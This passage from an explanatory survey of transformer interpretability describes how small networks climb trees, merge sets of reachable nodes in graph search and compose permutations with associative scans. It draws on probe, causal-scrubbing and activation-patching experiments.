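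Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the deduction heads to K-composition, in which an earlier head changes the keys of a later one, but their description fits Q-composition and V-composition better. In layer 2, the query comes from the goal that the first head fetched, which is Q-composition. The key can be the child's own token. The head then copies the parent that the first head left at the child's position, which is V-composition. If that reading is right, this network depends on the kind of relay that hardly mattered in the small attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed.

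### Testing the climb

Linear probes found the information where it must be for this account to be correct. Brinkmann and colleagues trained each probe on 8,000 examples and tested it on the same number. They report F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a probe finds everything it should, with no false positives.

| What the probe looks for | Where | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
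| The whole edge | at the child | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The whole edge | at the parent | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The goal | at positions on the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The low score at the parent is expected, because the causal mask prevents the parent from reading the child, which comes after it. But the probes don't show that later layers use the edges.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested their hypothesis with causal scrubbing, which swaps internal values that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. According to the hypothesis, the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal at the last position. For the goal M, that node is J. The head's output should therefore be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where J is two edges above the goal, even if the goal, the root and all the other edges are different. They made the corresponding swap for each of the six heads and measured how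 much of the performance remained. On their scale, 100% is the intact network and 0% is a network that gives all 35 tokens in the vocabulary equal scores.

For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance after the swaps. This is strong evidence that it climbs from the goal, because the swaps changed nearly everything about the input except the node that the head supposedly writes. If the head had also passed on other information that mattered, such as the identity of the goal's sibling, the swaps would have caused errors.

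On longer paths, swapping the output of any of the first four heads still did little harm. Swapping the output of the fifth or sixth head made the network confidently wrong, which is worse than guessing. This means the first four heads climb at any distance, but the last two must do something different when the goal is far away.

### Partial paths prepared in advance

Suppose the goal is H, seven edges below A. Climbing one edge per layer, the last position reaches only C by layer 6, which isn't enough to determine whether to turn to B or I. To handle such cases, the network also uses register tokens to climb from other nodes at the same time. Some of these tokens are commas, whose content was never useful. Others are parents in the edge list, which the network no longer needs at their original positions because the first layer has copied them to their children.

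A register token picks up some node in layer 1, and the deduction heads then climb from that node just as they do from the goal. In the last two layers, the last position reads register tokens whose partial paths overlap with its own, and this joins the paths. Brinkmann and colleagues call it path merging. Suppose one register token starts from E:

| Layer | Last position, with goal H | Register token |
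|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | E |
| 2 | G | D |
| 3 | F | C |
| 4 | E | B |
| 5 | reads the register token and gains D, C and B | |

The two paths meet at E, and the last position now has the route from H up to B, which is a child of A. A register token starting from F would have added only D and C. One starting from D would have shared no node with the last position's path of H, G, F and E, so layer 5 could not have joined the two paths.

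The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents them from using it. Their starting nodes therefore don't depend on the goal, and are mostly fixed. Across 1,000 trees, the register token at position 36 usually started from the node labelled 6. Brinkmann and colleagues traced this pattern to the weights of the first layer, where the code for a position matches the code for a particular label. The labels are random, so node 6 is no better a starting point than any other. A register token starts from a different node if its usual one hasn't appeared in the prompt yet, or is a leaf and so never occurs as a parent. Because several register tokens start from different nodes, there is a fair chance that one of those nodes is on the route.

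Joining partial paths resembles pointer doubling but is less efficient. After layer 4, each partial path covers three edges, so one merge produces a path of at most six. Pointer doubling covers eight hops in five layers because every position along the chain stores its own reference. The random order of the edges may explain the difference. A child's position can look up its parent's edge only if that edge comes earlier in the prompt, which happens about half the time. In the task Sanford and colleagues used, every reference points backwards, so every position can follow its reference. *Searching a graph* returns to networks that merge sets of reachable nodes at every node.

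### Replacing what the register tokens hold

One of three experiments on the register tokens used a linear probe to recover the partial path from the vector at each register token after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of 92.82%. This result is not fully independent of the attention maps, because Brinkmann and colleagues chose the path the probe should find by checking the maps for where the heads had copied from. The high score therefore shows only that the vectors contain what the maps suggest they contain.

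The second experiment blocked the reads and left the stored vectors unchanged. Brinkmann and colleagues set the last position's attention to register tokens to zero in the final two layers to find which register tokens mattered in a few example trees. The ones that mattered in the published examples are at position 36 or later, near the end of the edge list. This makes sense, because a position early in the list can attend to only a few edges and so has little of the tree to climb.

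The third is the most informative. Brinkmann and colleagues used trees with long paths and looked only at forks, where more than one branch is possible. They replaced the vectors at the register tokens after layer 4 with vectors from another tree of the same kind, then measured the change in the logit difference. They repeated this ten times, with 1,000 samples each time.

- With the goal up to four edges away, the replacement had no effect.
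- At five edges, the effect was minimal.
- Beyond five edges, it was large.

The short distances serve as a control, because foreign vectors should have caused errors there too if they simply disrupted the network. They start causing errors only at distances where the network has too few layers to finish the climb from the goal, as the hypothesis predicts.

But the replacement changed everything stored at those positions, so the experiment doesn't prove that the partial path is what matters. A more precise test would replace only the path and predict the new answer. For the goal H, one could use a register token from a tree where C's parent is I instead of B. If the last position merges the two paths, the network should turn from A to I.

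### Looking one step ahead

Even with foreign vectors at the register tokens, the network kept some of its ability to choose correctly on long paths. Part of the reason is a fallback that Brinkmann and colleagues call one-step lookahead, in which the network favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This helps even without information about the route, because a leaf is a dead end unless it is the goal.

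Heads in layers 5 and 6 implement the fallback. They attend to the stored edges, except those that start at the current node. Each edge they read lowers the logit of its child and raises that of its parent. Every node already on the path also loses some of its own logit. Suppose the network has reached J in the example tree and every edge counts equally:

| Node | As a child | As a parent | Total |
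|---|---|---|---|
| K, child of J with two children | not counted | +2 | +2 |
| L, child of J and a leaf | not counted | 0 | 0 |
| E, elsewhere with one child | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| N, elsewhere with two children | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| H, elsewhere and a leaf | −1 | 0 | −1 |

K scores higher than its sibling L. For nodes elsewhere in the tree, Brinkmann and colleagues expect the two contributions to roughly cancel, as they do for E. They don't cancel for N, so equal counting can't be the full explanation. In another tree, a node like N could tie with the correct child.

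In probes at the last position, the F1 score for identifying the current node's children rose from zero after layer 4 to 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. The score for identifying leaf nodes rose from 49.71% after layer 5 to 95.76% after layer 6.

The fallback is crude, but it suits the training data. A route of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, which leaves only two for wrong turns, so most wrong turns lead straight to a leaf. The fallback is much less useful near the top of the example tree, where nodes B and I both have children, so the network has to climb from the goal or use a stored partial path there.

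Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing with one change. In the last two layers, they left alone whatever the heads read from the register tokens and the children's positions, and swapped the rest. The model kept most of its performance at all path lengths. This suggests that whatever the last two heads contribute on long paths comes from these two groups of positions. The experiment doesn't test what the positions contain, because it left them out of the swaps.

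### What the interventions add to attention maps

Averaged attention maps are the main evidence for the tree in the multiplication network, but they would be of little use here because the position that the head in layer 3 should read changes with the order of the edges. Causal scrubbing avoids this problem by specifying what each head should read by content, as the node a given number of edges above the goal, rather than by position.

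The work by Brinkmann and colleagues also complements Muşat's tests on chains, which gave stronger evidence for where the heads read than for what they copy. Brinkmann and colleagues have strong evidence for what the heads write on short paths, but their evidence for where exactly the heads read comes from maps of individual inputs and a few blocked connections. Neither study has strong causal evidence for both where the heads read and what they write.

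In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained similar networks, with eight layers and one head per layer, on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. Given the end of one branch, the network had to name the branch's first node. They measured how much of the last position's attention to edges fell on the correct branch. With three or more branches, this share was well above chance in networks that solved the task and close to chance in networks that failed. In successful networks, attention also moved from the goal towards the centre over successive layers. These attention maps suggest, but do not by themselves establish, that the networks climb backward from the goal.

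With two branches, however, the share was about one half in both the network that succeeded and the one that failed. Xu and colleagues suspect that the successful network followed one branch outwards and, if that didn't lead to the goal, chose the other. That is plausible, but the attention weights also fit other explanations, and they did not intervene on the network to rule those out.

The evidence for Brinkmann and colleagues' mechanism has gaps too. In *Circuit Discovery*, course notes by Yao and Prakash (2024), Prakash comments that the causal experiments test the parts separately, and that a causal test of the whole mechanism would make the results more convincing. Such a test would replace all the heads' outputs and the register tokens at once, each with a value that the account treats as equivalent. The later scrubbing experiment comes closer because it accounts for the fallback and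 the register tokens, but it does so by leaving them untouched.

Brinkmann and colleagues also trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analyzed it only on lists that begin with the leaves and work up to the root. In such a list, a child's position can't attend to the edge above it, because that edge comes later. The network therefore has to climb at the last position or at register tokens near the end. If the list starts from the root instead, the edge above always comes first, and every child's position can climb on its own. Preliminary observations suggest similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens, but Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test these causally, so the numbers above apply only to lists that begin with the leaves.

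The network's design also made it easier to analyze. Each layer has only one head, so no other head in that layer can compensate when a researcher changes it, and each head usually attends to a single position. A larger model could split the same climb across many heads, which would make it much harder to find.

### Why training found the climb

The star graphs also show that a transformer doesn't necessarily learn to climb when the task requires it. Xu and colleagues trained each network on branches of a single length. The small network learned the task when each branch had three nodes but failed completely when each had four, even with 16 or 32 layers instead of eight. The failed networks learned to name one of the centre's neighbours and then memorized the training examples.

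Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbed five edges with only six layers, probably because of its training signal. On a star graph, the network is scored only on the first move, which requires the complete climb. In Brinkmann and colleagues' task, it has to predict every move on the route, and the last ones are easy. With M as the goal, the move from J to K takes only one step up from M, so a single deduction head helps. A second one helps with the move from I to J, and so on. The paths also vary in length. Training on Muşat's chains required the same kind of gradual help.

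Written steps can also provide this help. Xu and colleagues trained the small network with ICoT, starting from written-out climbs. It then solved graphs with two branches of six nodes, twice the length it had managed before, without writing out any steps.

A transformer that can write out its steps and refer back to them needs very little depth. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on the same kind of task, a transformer with one layer and one head can write the path from the goal up to the root, because each step looks up only one parent. With a second head, it can also write the path back down. One head finds the next node, while the other tracks the direction and switches it when the root appears. The paper also proves that gradient descent finds these weights and that they work on trees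 outside the training data. This network stores the partial path as readable text, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' network stores it in the vectors at the last position and at a few commas.

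## Searching a graph: sets of reachable nodes that can double at each layer

A network searching a tree can climb from the goal without choosing between paths, because each node has at most one parent. Nodes in a general directed graph can have several parents as well as several children, so the search can fork in both directions. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on such graphs and developed a method that reconstructs the attention tree behind each answer.

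The prompt lists a graph's edges in random order, followed by a start node and a goal node, and the network has to name the next node on a route from the start to the goal. The graphs have no loops, and a route always exists. In one example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, so the answer is 3. Following the edges backward from 6 leads to 3, but 3 has two parents, 8 and 2.

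Graph search is also a minimal form of proof search. If each edge stands for a rule of the form "if X, then Y", a path from one statement to another is a proof. When Saparov and colleagues replaced the edges with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", training produced much the same results.

### Graphs without shortcuts

The difficulty of a problem depends on its lookahead, the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If $P$ is the route to the goal, and the $S_i$ are the other paths from the start that share no further node with it, the lookahead is

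$$L = \min\{\,|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\,\}.$$

Short wrong branches make a problem easier because the network can rule them out as soon as they end. In the example, the route 8→3→6 and the wrong branch 8→4→1 both have two edges, so the lookahead is 2.

Random graphs are poor training data for this task. Their lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur. A network trained on them got 93% of problems right at lookahead 4 but only 26% at lookahead 5.

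Saparov and colleagues therefore built graphs around several long branches from the start, with every lookahead equally common. Branches alone would let a model use shortcuts, since the start would be the only node without a parent and every other node would have exactly one. So they added a chain of nodes leading into the start, and further nodes with up to three parents and three children each. They call these graphs balanced.

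The network has six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. After training on 883 million balanced problems with up to 41 nodes, it answered correctly at least 96% of the time at every lookahead up to 20, the longest that fits. A network trained only on star graphs did nearly as well on balanced problems but solved only 65% of problems on ordinary random graphs.

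### Eight edges in four layers

The hypothesis is that each position holding a node's label stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, the position reads from a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. Take a path of eight edges, A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→I:

| Layer | A's set before | A reads from | That node's set | A's set after | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
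| 1 | A | B | B | A, B | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | B | B, C | A to C | 2 |
| 3 | A to C | C | C to E | A to E | 4 |
| 4 | A to E | E | E to I | A to I | 8 |

E's set already reaches I in layer 4 because E's position, like A's, has been merging sets all along. After $\ell$ layers, a set can cover $2^{\ell-1}$ edges.

On a chain, this works like pointer doubling. A pointer holds only one address, but a node in a graph can have several children, so a graph needs sets. Attention can form the union of two sets by adding vectors. If each vector has a positive entry for every member of its set, their sum has a positive entry for every node in either set. A head that attends to several nodes can merge all their sets at once.

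The goal is reachable from the start in every problem, so A's complete set doesn't show which of A's children leads to I. The network also has to find that out, for example by checking which child's set contains I. Alternatively, it could run the process backwards and store at each node the nodes that lead to it. The set at I would then include B but not the first node of any dead end.

Brinkmann and colleagues' network, which had a causal mask, merged paths only in late layers and at a few register tokens. Without a mask, every node's position can help merge paths from the first layer onward.

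### Rebuilding the tree behind one answer

Averaged attention maps would help little here, as with Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, so Saparov and colleagues analyze one problem at a time, starting from the answer.

They first run the network normally and record its attention weights and logits. Then they change the last position's attention weights in the last layer one at a time, setting each to zero in one run and, in another, raising it to the largest weight in its row and rescaling the row. If either change lowers the logit of the network's answer by more than 0.4, they keep that read. They test raised weights because in some layers a position attended strongly to every token except one, and the low weight carried the information.

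They likewise keep a read in the earlier layers if changing it lowers the answer's logit by more than 0.4. They also keep it if changing it alters the log of the attention weight of a last-layer read they have already kept by more than $\sqrt{d}/20$, where $d$ is the length of the network's vectors.

Next they patch features of the input to find out why each read happens. Suppose A's position reads from C's position in layer 3. They replace the label C in the input with one that the graph doesn't use, hold the attention weights of the earlier layers fixed, and recompute the query at A and the key at C. If the new query matches the old key less well, A's position contained the label C, and the head used it to find its target. If the new key matches the old query less well, the same is true of C's position. They test every node label this way, and test every position by setting its position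 code to zero. They count a feature if patching it changes the match between query and key by more than $\sqrt{d}/10$.

The last step works upwards from the input. Initially, each position contains only its own label and place in the prompt. Saparov and colleagues accept a read if both of its ends already contain the features it depends on, and the reading position then gains those features. For instance, they accept A's read from C only if earlier accepted reads brought the label C to A. Finally, they discard every read that no chain of accepted reads connects to the output. The result is an attention tree for that one problem, with a list of the features that each position contains.

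None of these steps assumes path merging, so in principle the method could reveal a quite different algorithm. Saparov and colleagues use the idea only when they classify the reads. They keep reads that merge two paths and reads that copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and drop all others. They call a problem explained if an unbroken chain of merges connects every node on the route to the last position.

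Because of its thresholds, the method can miss part of the computation. If two reads bring the same information, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, and the method misses both. It also misses information that arrives in many small portions, each worth less than 0.4. Saparov and colleagues didn't run the network with only the accepted reads, which would have shown whether those reads are enough. Muşat ran a test of that kind on chains. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging.

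### Merges behind right and wrong answers

They applied the method to 2,000 new problems, 100 at each lookahead from 1 to 19 and 100 on ordinary random graphs. In the network trained on balanced graphs, path merging explained between 92% and 99% of the problems in each group. In an untrained network, used as a control, it never explained more than 5%, so the method doesn't find merges in just any network.

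But an explained problem isn't necessarily a solved one. Another network saw only lookaheads up to 12 in training:

| Lookahead | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 99% | 96% | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Explained by path merging | 99% | 100% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 87% |

A graph of 41 nodes has room for only two branches of 17 edges, so an accuracy of 53% is about what guessing would achieve. Path merging still explained 87% of these problems. The gap is wider for the network trained on random graphs. At lookahead 5, path merging explained 88% of problems, but only 26% of the answers were right. An unbroken chain of merges shows that information about the whole route could reach the last position, but not that the network used it to find the right answer.

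Doubling is also an upper limit that the network does not always reach. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. For example, a merge in layer 3 would not be maximal if A's position gained only D from C when a position with both D and E was available. In the network trained on all lookaheads, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the group. Training did little to favor a higher share, because six layers of maximal merges could cover 32 edges and no problem required more than 20.

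Saparov and colleagues believe this is why the network trained up to lookahead 12 generalized to 13 and 14 but not much further. Their figures support this explanation only weakly. At lookaheads 17 to 19, 78% to 80% of that network's merges were maximal, compared with 84% to 86% in the network trained on all lookaheads. The difference is small, given that the first network did no better than guessing and the second was right at least 97% of the time.

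### Larger graphs and wider networks

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of up to 50 nodes, with 14 random seeds for each graph size. As the graphs got larger, fewer runs learned the task within 236 million examples, and at the largest sizes almost none did.

Making the networks wider didn't help. In a comparison of networks with between 0.9 and 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 nodes, the larger ones reached an early plateau sooner but weren't quicker to get from there to a full solution. Networks with a causal mask and rotary position encodings, a common choice in large language models, had the same trouble.

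Writing out the search steps did not remove the difficulty either. Saparov and colleagues trained networks to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to the last fork with an unexplored branch. Three layers were enough to learn the next step at every graph size they tried, but learning was still harder on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall. However, when the researchers scattered blank tokens among the visited nodes during training, accuracy on returning from a detour of 15 nodes rose from 15% to 87%.

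These 2024 results come from very small networks. Saparov and colleagues suggested that much larger models, or training that moves from easy to hard problems, might do better.

### What later work found about training and scale

Part of the difficulty comes from which solutions work on the training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to mark which nodes of an undirected graph are connected. The networks marked nearly every graph without error when tested on random graphs like those in training, but almost never did so on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains.

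Two layers should be enough for such chains. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers and no negative weights can handle distances of up to $3^L$ edges but no longer, which is nine edges for two layers. The reach triples with each layer because a node can read from any node whose set overlaps its own. If every set extends $r$ edges in each direction, two sets overlap when their nodes are up to $2r$ edges apart. The other node's set extends another $r$ edges, for a total reach of $3r$.

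The networks instead relied on a shortcut, predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. Ye and colleagues trace this to training graphs with distances beyond $3^L$. The network can't connect nodes that far apart, so it can reduce its error on these graphs only by using this shortcut. When they removed such graphs, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the chains. Removing too many graphs was also harmful. A one-layer network, which can reach three edges, failed on longer chains when trained only on distances up to two.

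This mismatch can't explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks failed on large graphs, because eight layers of maximal merges can cover 128 edges, while a balanced graph of 50 nodes has a lookahead of at most 24.

Too much supervision during training can also keep a model from learning to search. Frydenlund (2025), in *Excessive Supervision and Shortcuts Prevent In-Domain Learning of Trivial Graph Search*, examines language models that must write out the correct arm of a star graph. They do no better than guessing because a shortcut absorbs the training signal. Once the first node of an arm is given, a model can find each later node by looking up the next edge, without considering the goal. Frydenlund's models could solve the task after changes to the supervision.

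Xu and colleagues attribute the success of Saparov and colleagues' training to its mixture of lookaheads, which let the network build on easier problems. They also tested large language models without this mixture. After fine-tuning on star graphs with branches of a single length, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could name the first node of the right branch when branches had up to five nodes, but not six, compared with up to three for the small transformer.

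The models could apply a strategy to longer branches than those on which they could learn it. After training on shorter branches, the best models did better than chance on branches of up to eight nodes. On graphs beyond its training, 95% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, as if the model had started from the goal and stopped too early.

GPT-5.4 reached seven nodes from a few examples in the prompt. Xu and colleagues published these results in April 2026. AISI's later figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the limits may no longer hold.

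Whether scale helps also depends on the graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained each network on a single fixed graph that never appeared in the prompt. Given two nodes, the network had to predict whether a path leads from the first to the second. Larger networks did better on grids, where each node has a list of coordinates and a path exists exactly when each of the second node's coordinates is at least as large as the first's. Network size helped much less on graphs made of many separate chains, where adding nodes to each chain helped more than enlarging the network.

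Path merging is only one of several ways transformers learn to find paths. A network that has learned a grid's coordinates can compare two nodes directly, without a tree of reads. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes transformers that predict shortest paths using distances between the vectors they have learned for edges.

### Looking ahead before each written step

A network that writes out its search only has to choose one move at a time, and it can use its depth to choose better moves. In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi worked out how much each layer helps with depth-first search on directed graphs that may contain loops.

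Two layers are enough for plain depth-first search. In one construction, the first layer joins each edge's source to its target, and each visited node to the one before it. In the second layer, one head gives a high score to every child of the current node and cancels that score for children already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the network moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise goes back.

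A single layer can't first join source and target, so the last position has to take in information about every edge at once. Ma and Sojoudi measure size as the number of heads times vector length times numerical precision. They prove that on dense graphs with $N$ nodes, a single layer needs a size at least proportional to $N^2$, whereas two layers need only about $N \log N$. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) also gives constructions with at most two layers for depth-first search and for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

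Further layers let the network check where a child leads before moving there. For each edge, the second layer stores the nodes within one step of its source and those within one step of its target. Each added layer doubles this radius by merging stored sets, and the last layer picks an unvisited child whose set contains the goal. With $k \ge 3$ layers, the network looks ahead

$$L = 1 + 2^{\,k-3}$$

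edges, where the 1 is the move to the child itself.

| Layers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges ahead | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |

In the eight-edge example, a network with six layers could determine from A that B leads to I. With five layers, it could not determine which branch leads to I until its search came within five edges of I.

All the theoretical results have machine-checked proofs in Lean. The network checks only whether the goal is within range, so it may pick a child on a longer route when a shorter one exists. Although the sets of reachable nodes can double at each layer, Ma and Sojoudi don't claim that looking ahead exponentially shortens the search in the worst case.

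Their proof that training finds the construction also covers only the two-layer version, with the first layer fixed in advance and training graphs that all share one carefully chosen shape. In their experiments, this version eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test search states from random 16-node graphs. Whether training can also find the deeper versions, with their growing sets of reachable nodes, remains open.

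## Tracking a shuffled order: combining neighbouring blocks of moves

A network can merge sets of reachable nodes in any order and get the same result, but changing the order of moves in a shuffle can change the outcome. Suppose three objects are in a row, ABC, and each move rearranges whatever is in the three places. Swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, but the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. A network that computes the final row must therefore respect the order of the moves, though it needn't apply them one at a time.

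There are six possible moves: do nothing, swap any two places (three ways), shift everything left so that the first object goes to the end, or shift everything right. Here is a sequence of eight:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | swap 1–2 | swap 2–3 | shift left | swap 1–2 | swap 1–3 | shift left | swap 2–3 | shift left |
| Row afterwards | BAC | BCA | CAB | ACB | BCA | CAB | CBA | BAC |

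Any two moves in succession have the same effect as one of the six moves. For example, moves 1 and 2 together turn ABC into BCA, which is a shift left. Combining moves this way is called permutation composition. It is associative, meaning $(ab)c = a(bc)$, so the moves can be grouped in any way, including as a tree, as long as their order stays the same.

| Round | Blocks of moves | What each block amounts to |
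|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | shift left, swap 1–3, swap 1–2, swap 1–3 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | swap 2–3, shift right |
| 3 | 1–8 | swap 1–2 |

The result is again BAC, reached in three rounds instead of seven successive compositions. A block product such as "shift right" is a rule for changing any row of objects, so a network can combine moves 5 to 8 before it has computed the row that the first four moves produce.

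If the network has to report the row after every move, each position needs its own tree, and the trees can share their parts. Let $a_t$ be the move at position $t$ and $h_{t,\ell}$ the block product that this position holds after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_{t,0} = a_t, \qquad h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1},$$

with the earlier block on the left and "do nothing" for positions before the start. After layer $\ell$, position $t$ holds the product of the last $2^\ell$ moves. Position 8 reads position 7 in the first layer, position 6 in the second and position 4 in the third. This procedure is an associative scan, and for 100 moves it takes seven layers. It covers distance as fast as pointer doubling, but the reads go to fixed distances, so the network doesn't have to find an address first.

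### A transformer that runs the scan

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can run this scan for any machine with a fixed number of states. For sequences of length $T$, the construction uses $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers with two attention heads each. In layer $\ell$, one head attends to its own position and the other to the position $2^{\ell-1}$ steps earlier. The construction represents positions as points on a circle, so moving back a fixed distance is a rotation by a fixed angle, which the head's weights can apply.

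The feed-forward network then composes the two blocks. Each block is a list of where places 1, 2 and 3 go. A shift left sends place 1 to 3, place 2 to 1 and place 3 to 2, which gives (3, 1, 2), and swapping places 1 and 3 gives (3, 2, 1). Composing them means looking up each entry of the first list in the second. Here 3 leads to 1, 1 leads to 3, and 2 stays at 2. The result, (1, 3, 2), is the swap of places 2 and 3 that the table shows for moves 1 to 4.

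A network can do this lookup with sums and a cutoff at zero. With $n$ places, it has one unit for every pair $(q, q')$, so it needs about $n^2$ units, however long the sequence is. Each unit takes entry $q'$ of the second list, adds $n$ if the first list sends $q$ to $q'$, subtracts $n$, and replaces any negative total with zero. The unit therefore outputs the entry if the first list sends $q$ to $q'$, and zero otherwise.

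A network with too few layers to combine moves in stages may have to be enormous. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer feed-forward networks, which have to combine all $k$ moves at once. To learn the task perfectly, these networks need a width that grows exponentially with $k$. Combining neighbouring pairs in stages instead takes about $\log k$ layers.

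### Why five objects are different from three

With three objects, a tree isn't strictly necessary. Every move is equivalent to an optional swap of places 1 and 2, followed by zero, one or two left shifts. A swap reverses the direction of all shifts before it. The network therefore needs only two totals: whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and the number of shifts modulo 3, counting a shift as negative if an odd number of swaps follow it. The example has five swaps, and its shifts add up to 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 − 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 = −3, a multiple of three. The moves therefore reduce to one swap of places 1 and 2, which gives BAC. Attention can collect such totals in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is.

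Liu and colleagues prove that fixed-depth solutions exist for a large class of machines, called solvable, which includes shuffling up to four objects but not five. The reason goes back to a theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986, which uses shuffles to encode logic. Suppose that move $x$ happens only if one condition holds, and move $y$ only if another does. The full sequence is $x$, $y$, undo $x$, undo $y$, with each undo subject to the same condition as its move. The moves cancel unless both conditions hold. For the swaps 1–2 and 2–3, what remains when both hold is a shift right, so the final order shows whether both conditions were true.

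To evaluate a nested formula, we use these leftovers as the moves for the next level. With three objects, the leftovers are always shifts, and two shifts give the same result in either order, so the next level leaves nothing. With four objects, the trick fails one level later, and with five it works at every level. Tracking five objects is therefore as hard as evaluating any logical formula or simulating any machine with a fixed number of states, which makes it a good stand-in for many state-tracking problems. If a transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and ordinary (logarithmic) precision could track five objects through sequences of every length, it would contradict the standard conjecture that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

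Liu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks on sequences of 100 moves to see what they would learn. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all positions for the best of 20 runs.

| Task | 3 layers | 7 layers | 9 layers | 13 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects | 47.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Four objects | 22.0 | 50.8 | 91.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
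| Five objects, even rearrangements only | 32.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five objects | 14.6 | 32.8 | 86.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |

The results follow the theory only loosely. Tracking four objects has a fixed-depth solution, yet it took nearly as many layers as tracking five. The even rearrangements of five objects (those made from an even number of swaps) are in theory as hard to track as the full set, but networks with six layers got 98.8% right. Combining blocks strictly in pairs would cover only 64 moves in six layers, so those networks must have combined more than two blocks in some layers or found another method. Liu and colleagues didn't try to determine which.

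### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied the internal workings of the networks. They worked mostly with Pythia and GPT-2, two families of open language models, and trained them on a million sequences of 100 moves, holding back a tenth for analysis. Each sequence shuffled three or five objects, and the network had to give their order after every move. The default model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers and had already been trained on ordinary text.

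They first worked out what results four possible algorithms would produce under two kinds of measurement. One measurement is prefix patching, a form of activation patching. It uses two sequences that differ only in their first move and therefore end in different rows. They run the network on one sequence, but at a chosen layer they overwrite the vectors at positions 1 to $t$ with those from the other. If the answer changes to the other sequence's row, those positions still carried the information about the first move that the network needed. In the eight-move tree, this information travels from position 1 to positions 2, 4 and 8, so the prefix that must be overwritten doubles with each layer.

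The other measurement is a linear probe at the last position, trained to predict either the final row or its parity. Parity is whether the row is an odd or even number of swaps away from the start. It depends on the number of swaps but not on their order, and knowing it halves the number of possible rows. After five swaps, for example, only BAC, ACB and CBA are possible.

| Algorithm | Prefix needed to change the answer | Sequence length at which the probe can read the row | Parity |
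|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one move per layer | one position longer per layer | one move longer per layer | no earlier than the row |
| Parallel: fixed number of layers | jumps to the whole sequence | all lengths at once | early, at all lengths |
| Associative: the scan | doubles per layer | doubles per layer | no earlier than the row |
| Parity-first: parity in parallel, the rest by a scan | jumps if the two final rows differ in parity, otherwise doubles | doubles per layer | early, at all lengths |

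The trained networks fell into two families, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-first algorithm. Both algorithms contain a scan. Patching and probing always placed a network in the same family, and sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which family that was.

Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. That isn't surprising for long sequences, because a 12-layer network that handled one move per layer could track only twelve moves. The absence of the fully parallel algorithm is more informative, because networks could have used it for three objects. Instead, they took more layers for longer sequences.

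In the parity-first family, the evidence for the shortcut is partly causal. When the two sequences ended in rows of different parity, patching showed that the network had gathered the parity at the last position by about layers 3 to 5. Overwriting earlier positions in later layers could still move the answer towards the right row, but left its parity wrong. With three objects, the probe gave the correct row a probability of about one third from around the second layer, as expected if the network had computed only the parity.

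These networks also have parity heads, which attend mainly to moves that change the parity. Li and colleagues scored every head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to such moves than to others. The top heads in the parity-first networks scored 90.1% with three objects and 83.6% with five. No head in the associative networks scored above 5.9%.

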